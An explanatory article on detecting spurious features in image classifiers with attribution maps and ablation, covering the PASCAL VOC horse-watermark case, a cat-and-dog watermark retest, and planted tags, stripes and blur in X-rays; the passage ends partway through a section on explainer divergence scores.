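# Finding spurious features in classifiers with attribution, and when removing them restores generalisation

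## Spurious features, attribution scores and ablation

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or short texts, into categories. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network. They give it many examples, each labelled with the right category, and adjust its weights until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn to match them in a way nobody intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows well in ordinary photographs but fail when the cow stands on a beach. Most cows in the training data stood on grass, so the networks had learned to treat grass as evidence for "cow".

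The animal's shape is a core feature here because the task is about its link to the label, and people expect that link to hold in new data. Grass is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data through a link that may not hold elsewhere, and doesn't hold in beach photographs. Such a difference between training data and later data is called distribution shift. The kind that matters for shortcuts is a change in the association between the spurious feature and the label.

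Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection does not expose the problem, because grass predicts cows there too. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In training, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. A simple network learned the position instead of the shape, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the positions varied.

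### Why training favours the easy feature

Training only rewards agreement with the labels. If grass and cow shape both predict the label, nothing in the training objective favours shape, so the network relies on whichever feature it learns more easily. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) identifies noise as a second reason networks learn shortcuts. If the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, as when cows are half hidden behind fences but the grass is very uniform, the spurious feature predicts the labels better on the training data. Large networks can then memorise the few exceptions.

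The preference for simple features can be extreme. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, and scrambling all the others left their outputs unchanged. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, describe a similar tendency to favour a simple, weakly predictive feature over a more complex one that predicts the label better.

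A few counterexamples in the training data seem to be enough for a network to learn the core feature alongside a spurious one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used images made of two halves, one with a simple spurious feature and the other with the core feature. When the spurious half matched the label every time, the network used only that half and misclassified every image in its worst category of mismatched halves. When the two matched 99% or 95% of the time, the network also learned the core feature, and the researchers could decode it from the network's internals with close to the best achievable accuracy. So a network that relies on a spurious feature may or may not have learned the core feature as well.

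### Scoring the inputs

An attribution score is a number estimating how much an input feature or an internal component contributed to a classifier's output. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Take an invented cow detector with two features, each between 0 and 1: how cow-like the shape in the picture is, and how much grass there is. Its output is

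$$f = 1 \times \text{shape} + 2 \times \text{grass} - 1.5$$

and a positive output means "cow". A cow in a meadow has shape 0.9 and grass 0.8, so $f = 0.9 + 1.6 - 1.5 = 1.0$, which is right. Weight times value gives the two attribution scores, 0.9 for shape and 1.6 for grass. The same cow on a beach, with no grass, gets −0.6 and the detector misses it. An empty meadow gets 0.1 and counts as a cow.

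These scores are measured against a baseline of zero shape and zero grass. Against an average picture with 0.5 of each, shape scores $1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$ and grass $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, so grass still leads, but by less. The choice of baseline matters for most of the methods below, and often no choice is obviously right.

A deep network has no single weight for each feature. The closest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly, and the simplest attribution method multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show that this method fails on the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at $x = 1$. The gradient at $x = 2$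 is therefore zero, so the method gives $x$ a score of zero even though $x$ is the function's only feature.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always sum to the function's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. For the cow detector, 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which is the difference between 1.0 and −1.5. A variable that has no effect on the function gets a score of exactly zero.

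Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each one contributed, until it reaches the pixels. Bias terms aside, the total stays the same from layer to layer. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) timed the method at about 204 explanations a second on one image network, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues object that layer-wise relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, if their internal wiring differs.

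### Scoring internal components

Researchers also score the parts inside a network, such as neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. An attention head moves information between positions in a text or image. An SAE decomposes a model's activations (the numbers it computes between its input and output) into many learned directions, called features, few of which are active at a time.

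The direct measurement is to run the network normally, run it again with the component $a$ forced to some other value $a'$, and compare. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write it as

$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid a \text{ set to } a') - m(x)$$

where $m$ is whatever output number is of interest. Choosing $a' = 0$ switches the component off. In the cow detector, switching off grass takes the meadow photograph from 1.0 to −0.6, an effect of −1.6, which is the attribution score again with its sign reversed.

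That takes one extra run per component per input, which is too slow for a large network. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a gradient estimate, $\nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$, which two forward passes and one backward pass supply for every component at once. The estimate is exact if the output depends on the component linearly. One such case comes up often: a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger model. If the probe reads the output of the sparse autoencoder directly, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, can score an SAE feature as

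$$(\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{P})(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction, $\mathbf{P}$ holds the probe's weights, and the bracketed term is the difference between the feature's average activation on inputs with the concept and on inputs without it. The score is again a weight times a value, and the subtraction gives a score of zero to features that are equally active on both kinds of input.

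Elsewhere the estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compares estimated with measured effects for connections inside a language model and finds a fairly weak correlation ($R^2$ = 0.27). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines the five most important components in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of the true effects. Most of the error came from curvature in the network downstream of the component, not from the component itself. One attention head in the language model GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by estimate. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces other errors to cancellation, where a component's direct influence on the output and its influence through later layers have opposite signs and the gradient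 nearly vanishes.

The estimates are still useful. Marks and colleagues found them accurate for SAE features outside the earliest layers, where they used a version of integrated gradients instead. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, so a few exact measurements can correct much of the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating high scores as a shortlist and then checking it by intervening on the network, which seems right.

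### Switching a feature off

Ablation means removing a feature's influence inside a trained classifier without retraining it. The three common ways to do this can give very different results.

Zero ablation sets the feature to zero. In the cow detector this leaves $f = \text{shape} - 1.5$, and since shape never exceeds 1, the detector never reports a cow. Mean ablation sets the feature to its average. If grass averages 0.5 over the training photographs, it now adds a constant 1.0, the formula becomes $f = \text{shape} - 0.5$, and the detector works on both beaches and meadows. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) nevertheless prefer zero ablation in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because it is strict, in that a concept's influence disappears completely only if the researcher has found every SAE feature that carries it.

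Projection ablation is for features that are spread over many neurons. The researcher first finds a concept direction, a direction in the model's activations that represents one concept, such as "grass present". A simple recipe takes the average activation over images with grass, subtracts the average over images without, and scales the result to length one. Calling that direction $w$, projection replaces each activation vector $z$ with

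$$\tilde z = z - \langle z, w\rangle\, w$$

so that nothing is left along $w$. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, point out a trap in the recipe. If most grass pictures contain cows, then the difference between the two averages is partly a difference between cows and other things, and projecting it out can remove some of the core feature along with the spurious one.

Retraining after removal goes further than any of these, because it fits some or all of the classifier again. For the cow detector, it would fix even the zero-ablated version by moving the constant from −1.5 to about −0.5. It can also put more weight on core features that the original classifier had learned but barely used. An accuracy gain after retraining therefore doesn't come from ablation alone.

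### Measuring a repair

We can sort photographs into four groups by whether they show a cow and whether they show grass. Suppose a classifier has the invented accuracies below before and after we ablate its grass feature.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 98% | 90% |
| Cow, no grass | 26% | 78% |
| No cow, grass | 20% | 76% |
| No cow, no grass | 96% | 92% |

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure in each column, is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the classifier does worst. It rises from 20% to 76%. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 84% on a balanced test set, where the spurious feature carries no information about the label, for instance because all four groups are the same size.

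On test data that resembles the training data, removing the shortcut lowers accuracy instead of raising it. If 47.5% of the test photographs show a cow on grass, 47.5% show neither a cow nor grass, and the other two groups make up 2.5% each, accuracy falls from 93.3% to 90.3%.

To judge how much of the possible repair an ablation achieved, researchers need a ceiling. An oracle classifier, trained on data without the spurious link, provides one. Karvonen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, propose a normalised score, the recovery score in what follows:

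$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after ablation} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{oracle accuracy} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

All three accuracies are measured on the balanced set. If the oracle reaches 92%, the cow classifier's recovery is (84 − 60) / (92 − 60) = 0.75, so ablation closed three quarters of the gap. An ablation that leaves accuracy unchanged scores 0, and one that lowers it to 52% scores −0.25. When the gap is small, small changes in accuracy move the score a lot. With an oracle at 62%, for example, a one-point gain would score 0.5.

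### Three separate questions

Someone who finds a high attribution score on grass and wants to remove it is relying on three different claims, which come apart in practice:

1. The classifier uses the feature.
2. The feature is spurious.
3. Removing the feature makes the classifier more accurate on new data.

An attribution score is direct evidence only about whether the classifier uses a feature, because it is computed from the classifier, an input and usually a baseline. According to Samek and colleagues, a feature scores high if it differs from the reference value and the output is sensitive to it. The score is still only an estimate of how the classifier uses the feature, which ablation can check.

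Being able to read a feature from a network's activations is weaker evidence that the network uses it than an attribution score or an ablation result. Deng and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in a set of face photographs where blond men were rare. One network, trained with a method that minimises the loss on the worst group, reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy, but a separate probe could still read the person's recorded sex from its activations 92.5% of the time. The probe result shows that the information was available for a later final layer to use, but not that the network's own final layer used it. When the researchers froze the rest of the network and fitted a new final layer on the biased data, worst-group accuracy was 40.7%, about the same as for a network trained in the ordinary way (40.0%).

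Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, which the attribution formula does not include. If the cow detector's owner decides to use it to find pasture, every weight and attribution score stays the same, but grass becomes the core feature and the cow becomes the shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues make the same argument about animals and their habitats, and Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A flagged feature is therefore one with a high attribution score that a person or a rule has then judged spurious. That judgement can be wrong even when the score is right.

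An attribution score and the judgement that a feature is spurious are not enough to tell whether removing the feature will help. That also depends on the new data. If cows there still stand on grass as often as before, removing grass lowers accuracy, as in the example where it fell from 93.3% to 90.3%. The ablation method matters too, since zero ablation ruined a detector that mean ablation repaired. The network also needs other features it can use instead. In the experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues where the spurious half of the image always matched the label, the network used only that half, so ablating it would leave the network guessing, even though the removed feature was spurious and the network really used it.

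## The watermark on the horse photographs

The best-known case of attribution exposing a spurious feature comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used to compare image classifiers on twenty kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two did about equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

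The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to draw relevance maps, which show the attribution score of every pixel. The network's high scores were on the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's were on a small copyright watermark in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this watermark because they came from the same horse-themed website, and apparently nobody had noticed it in years of using the collection.

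Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested the case further in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark and the network did not. First, the Fisher vector design computes separate statistics for separate areas of the image, which makes it easy to put weight on one corner. Second, the network had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with several horse-like categories, so it started with features that respond to the animals themselves.

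### Editing the photographs

An attribution map only estimates which features a classifier uses, so editing the photographs gives stronger evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the watermark hardly changed the neural network's output.

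Beyond those single images, the researchers compared each classifier's recall, the share of horse pictures it detects, on all test pictures with and without the watermark. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher on pictures with the watermark, and the network's was about the same on both. This comparison is weaker evidence than editing an image, because pictures from one website may resemble each other in other ways. The researchers ran into that problem with jumping hurdles, where the network detected horses better in pictures with hurdles even though the hurdles had no weight in its maps. Many of these pictures show the horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network did very well on horses in that pose.

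So the classifier used the watermark, and anyone can see that a copyright notice is spurious. Neither study tested whether removing the feature would make the classifier more accurate on new data. The researchers edited photographs but didn't edit or retrain the classifier.

### Clustering the relevance maps

Bach and colleagues found the watermark by looking at maps, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for one category into groups so that a person has to look at only a few examples from each group.

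The method first computes a relevance map for every picture in the category and shrinks it to a 20 × 20 grid. It then links each map to its most similar neighbours. Let $W$ be the table of links, with 1 where two maps are linked and 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal table that holds each map's number of links. The groups show up in the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

If the maps fall into completely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. Take six maps that form two separate triangles. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. Adding one link between the triangles changes the smallest three to 0, 0.44 and 3. Strictly speaking there is now one group, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still reveals two. Real data looks more like this, so the analyst looks for the jump, known as an eigengap. (Lapuschkin and colleagues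 used a normalised version of $L$, which makes categories of different sizes comparable.)

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the gaps suggested four groups. The high scores lay on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding scenery in another, and on the watermark in the other two, one for portrait-format pictures and one for landscape. Clustering the photographs themselves gave only one dense group, as did clustering the network's maps, so the four groups reflect how this classifier worked.

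The researchers already knew about the watermark, so this was more a check of the method than a discovery. SpRAy also found a shortcut they had missed when looking through maps of all twenty categories by eye, which is better evidence for the method. Some of the network's aeroplane maps formed a separate group with high scores along the top and bottom borders. The researchers had made their pictures square by copying the edge pixels outwards, which usually produced plain blue strips in the aeroplane pictures. To test whether the network was using these strips, they padded the pictures differently. Random noise in the strips lowered the aeroplane score the most, while plain sky-blue strips raised it for pictures without an aeroplane.

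Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that SpRAy groups maps by where the high scores are, so a watermark that moves around would probably end up in several groups. The separate portrait and landscape groups look like a mild case of this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to sort training pictures by whether they contained the shortcut, and report that it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few pictures went against the spurious correlation.

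### A retest with cats and dogs

High attribution scores on a watermark may mean that the classifier has learned to rely on it, or that the attribution method gives high scores to anything bright and sharp-edged, whatever the classifier learned. Distinguishing these explanations using only attribution maps requires maps from classifiers that had no reason to learn the watermark.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained some. They took 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs and made three versions of the collection, with a translucent logo near the top of some pictures:

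- confounded: the watermark is on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats
- balanced: it is on half of each
- no watermark: it is on none

In each setting they trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the data and from five random starting points. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

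| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | No-watermark test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The confounded networks learned the shortcut, since their AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark carries no information. The balanced networks do about equally well on all three test sets.

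The researchers then made two copies of each of 1,440 test pictures, one with the watermark and one without, and computed attribution scores for both. They used five methods: integrated gradients; Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the picture; deconvolution, which runs the network's operations backwards to the pixels; and two versions of LRP. LRP-ε adds a small constant to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and LRP-αβ handles positive and negative contributions separately. For comparison, they also applied an edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a classifier.

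Their measure is the relative importance of the watermark,

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average absolute score per pixel in the watermark area}}{\text{average absolute score per pixel in the whole picture}}$$

The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12% of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means that about 24% of the total score falls on the watermark.

### Why the authors settle on salience

Clark and colleagues consider five hypotheses. If attribution tracks information about the label, RIW should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. It should also be about as high on pictures without the watermark, because an empty spot at the top is then evidence for "cat". If attribution tracks suppressors, RIW should be slightly lower for the balanced networks than for the confounded ones, and much lower for the no-watermark networks. If it tracks novelty, the watermark should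 score high only in the no-watermark networks. If it tracks visual salience, RIW should be high for every network whenever the picture has a watermark. The fifth hypothesis is that none of these explains the scores, or that several do together.

The first two columns of figures below show how much of the variance in RIW each factor explains. The last three show the average RIW on watermarked cat pictures for each training setting.

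| Method | Watermark in the picture | Confounded or balanced training | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

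For every attribution method, whether the picture has a watermark explains at least 45% of the variance, while whether the watermark was informative in training explains at most 3%. On pictures without the watermark, RIW is close to 1 in all three settings. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results. Of the five hypotheses, salience fits this pattern best.

A further experiment helps clarify what "salience" means here. The researchers stored the same pictures with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. AUROC was almost the same as before, and the confounded networks' score still fell from 0.92 to 0.78 on balanced data. But adding the watermark now lowered RIW in all three settings with LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, and for the confounded and balanced networks with integrated gradients. Deconvolution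 and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance.

This is unsurprising given the formulas. Integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline, which is usually zero. Zero is black on the normal scale, so a pale watermark is far from the baseline and can get a large score, but on the reversed scale it is close to the baseline. For such methods, much of the score probably reflects distance from an arbitrary reference colour. This can hide a real shortcut as well as flag a false one, since the confounded networks relied on the watermark under both scales.

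Clark and colleagues found much the same in a second study, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded setting, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles, so darkness and brightness were equally informative. All the methods except deconvolution still gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, in every training setting.

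### How far the conclusion reaches

The 3% figure covers only the confounded and balanced networks. When the no-watermark networks are included, the training setting explains 8% to 31% of the variance, so what a network learned does affect its map. But the effect is in the wrong direction, because watermarks get the most importance in the maps of networks trained without them.

Those high scores may accurately reflect what the networks respond to, but they don't show that the networks learned a shortcut. The no-watermark networks' AUROC drops from 0.90 on clean pictures to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, so an unfamiliar watermark does disturb their output. It seems to push predictions towards "cat", since the drop is larger when most of the watermarks are on dogs.

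The 3% also comes from pooling pictures with and without the watermark, and half of those have no watermark to score. The published averages and standard errors give a rough estimate for watermarked cat pictures alone. With LRP-αβ, the confounded and balanced networks average 2.11 and 1.77, and individual pictures vary around those averages with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the training setting explains about 19% of the variance. For integrated gradients, it explains about 11%. The two sets of scores still overlap too much to diagnose a network from one map, but an average over hundreds of pictures separates them.

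This kind of comparison depends heavily on the reference network. Compared with a balanced network, the confounded one correctly shows more reliance on the watermark. But it is easy to make the mistake of training the reference on pictures without watermarks, and someone who did so would see 2.11 against 3.18 and conclude that the confounded network was safer.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful comparison using three networks: the one under suspicion, one that learned the same task from balanced data, and one that learned to predict the suspected attribute, such as a person's sex. For each network, the method ranks regions of the picture by average attribution score, and it then correlates the rankings. Because all three networks process the same pictures, salience that affects them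 equally should largely cancel out. On face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations varied with how strongly the attribute was associated with the label in training. However, the auditor must already suspect the attribute and have labels for it, and could also use those labels to measure accuracy on a balanced set directly.

Signed scores might separate the settings better. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so two watermark pixels that contribute +3 and −3 to "dog" count as much as two that contribute +3 each. In a confounded network the watermark should mostly push towards "dog", while in a balanced network its contributions should roughly cancel. With integrated gradients, the signed scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, so adding the watermark changes their total by exactly as much as it changes the output. But that change may not fall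 on the watermark's own pixels, and you could learn as much from editing the picture as from the total alone. Hinns and Martens average signed scores within each part of a picture before taking the absolute value. The watermark scored well above the mane in their horse and zebra pictures, although they put watermarks only on zebras, so this doesn't test the balanced case. Clark and colleagues have published their code, so a signed version of their analysis should be easy to run.

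LRP's developers do not seem to have published a reply. Delzer and Bender's study, from the university where several of them worked, came out two months later and still uses LRP maps to find shortcuts, but it isn't a response. One likely objection is that Clark and colleagues tested one small network design and left every method at its default settings. Clark and colleagues argue that tuning requires examples of what the map should show, which people looking for unknown shortcuts don't have.

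The retest also differs from the horse study. Clark and colleagues describe their LRP settings as the ones that led to the horse finding, but their αβ values were those used for that study's deep network, whose maps did not highlight the watermark. The maps that did came from the Fisher vector classifier, with different rules. The watermark's salience alone doesn't explain why it dominated one classifier's map and not the other's. The different rules may account for some of the difference, and the network also worked from smaller images, in which the lettering may have been hard to make out.

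The horse finding still holds, because editing the images changed the Fisher vector classifier's predictions. The balanced cat and dog networks show how attribution maps can mislead without that check. Their maps give the watermark about 1.7 times the average importance, so a person could easily flag it as spurious, yet their AUROC stays between 0.886 and 0.892 regardless of the watermark. Removing its influence would not improve these networks, and could lower their accuracy if they use those pixels to cancel the watermark out of the image behind it.

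## Hospital tags, stripes and blur planted in X-rays

The watermark studies tested attribution on a shortcut the researchers already knew about, but someone checking a finished classifier usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their motivating example is an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

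The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves so that they would know the right answer in advance. They used hand X-rays in five age bands, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each collection, they altered the training images of one class by adding a small text tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background. On the hand X-rays, for example, they put an "MGH" tag on the pre-puberty images.

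### Checking that a network relies on the signal

A network might ignore a planted signal, so Adebayo and colleagues first measured how much each network relied on it. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the altered class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to that class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{altered class after adding the signal} \mid \text{another class before})$$

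If adding a tag changes the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 900 of 1,000 such hand X-rays, the score is 0.9. The study counts a network as reliant if it scores above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every signal and every class. It doesn't cover networks in between, which may well be more common in practice.

This is the same kind of test as pasting the horse watermark onto a sports car, repeated over many images, and it establishes whether the classifier uses the feature. The researchers know the feature is spurious because they planted it, but they note that judging whether a feature is spurious normally takes domain expertise. They did not test whether removing the feature would make the classifier more accurate.

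### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

The study covers four attribution methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. The study compares pairs of attribution maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The study treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

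They made three kinds of comparison:

- Known signal: a reliant network's map of an image with the signal, against an ideal map in which only the signal has a score. A high value is good.
- Unknown signal: a reliant network's map of an ordinary image, against a normal network's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because a person who sees only ordinary images would notice nothing unusual.
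- False alarm: a normal network's map of an image with the signal, against the reliant network's map of it. A stricter version uses the ideal map instead. A high value is bad, because the map suggests a shortcut that the network doesn't use.

The results for the hand X-rays are below, with the stricter version of the false-alarm measure.

| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known | Blur, unknown |
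|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

With a known tag, all four methods do reasonably well and guided backpropagation does best. But the maps of normal networks, which ignore the tag, also resemble the tag-only map. On the dog photographs, the maps make it almost impossible to tell the two kinds of network apart. The plain gradient scores 0.71 for reliant networks and 0.76 for normal ones, so the maps fit the shortcut slightly better when the network doesn't use it. The balanced networks in the watermark retest gave the same kind of false alarm. Results for the stripes were similar to the tag results.

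All four methods failed on background blur, even when the researchers knew about it. Similarity to the ideal map was 0.13 to 0.21 on hands, 0.13 to 0.31 on knees and 0.29 to 0.35 on dogs. This fits what a person would see, since a map that highlights the background doesn't show that the problem is its sharpness. But a second table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems, from its labels, to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays. The two tables are hard to reconcile, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain.

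The unknown-signal column is also hard to interpret because gradient maps are noisy. The similarity of 0.37 between the reliant network's maps and a normal network's is weak, but two normal networks trained from different starting points may be no more alike. The weak similarity may therefore not be a sign of the reliant network's problem. Without a baseline comparing normal networks, only the high values for guided backpropagation are clear evidence that a person would miss the problem.

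### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't score pixels. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) trains a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on example images of a concept from its activations on other images. It uses that classifier's weights as the concept's direction, then measures how sensitive the model's output for a class is to a move in that direction.

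When the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the network relied on it, with fewer false alarms than the pixel methods. It did not detect reliance on blur, even when they tested for blur. They also considered an auditor who tests only medically sensible concepts, here six parts of the hand and wrist. Scores for these concepts did not differ detectably between networks that relied on a spurious feature and normal networks, so the scores would not have led the auditor to suspect a tag.

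One way around this is to generate the list of concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. In the researchers' test, this approach separated the tag into its own segment in only 25% of images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The other kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence, which is how much the loss on a test image would change if the training image were given more weight. For a test image with a tag, the most influential training images included more tagged ones in a network that relied on the tag than in a normal network. The same was true of stripes and blur, but the difference appeared only when the test image contained the signal. A common check on the quality of these rankings is the share of top training images that have the same class as the test image. That share was higher in the reliant networks, so the check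 could make a faulty classifier look more trustworthy.

The practical advice is fairly narrow in that someone who already suspects a visible signal can check it by computing attribution on images that contain the signal, for the class associated with it.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers ran a study with 200 participants to test what people would conclude from the explanations, which similarity scores don't measure. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but didn't warn the other (the blind group). The table gives the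 median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal classifier, blind | Normal classifier, warned | Reliant classifier, blind | Reliant classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the reliant classifier, with a median of 2. Participants shown SmoothGrad did not reject it, even after a warning.

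"Ineffective" perhaps slightly overstates the result for the blind group. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating fell from 4 for the normal classifier to 3 for the reliant one, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. All three kinds of explanation significantly lowered the blind group's ratings of the reliant classifier in the statistical sense, but influential training images seem to have made people doubt both classifiers equally, which is less useful. The explanations therefore gave the blind group some useful information, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop a deployment.

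### Whether the information is in the explanations at all

People may miss an unknown shortcut because the explanations contain no trace of it, or because they contain a trace that people can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) separated these two cases by replacing the person with a second classifier. It receives one explanation at a time and has to decide whether the network being explained relies on a shortcut.

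For each planted signal, they trained 100 reliant networks and 100 clean ones. Explanations from 70 networks of each kind served to train the second classifier, and explanations from the other 30 of each kind served to test it. The divergence score is its accuracy on the unseen networks, so 50% means that it found nothing useful. There is some theory behind this. For an ideal classifier, the training loss in bits would be

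$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if reliant and clean networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for the formula to hold, so the researchers report accuracy instead.

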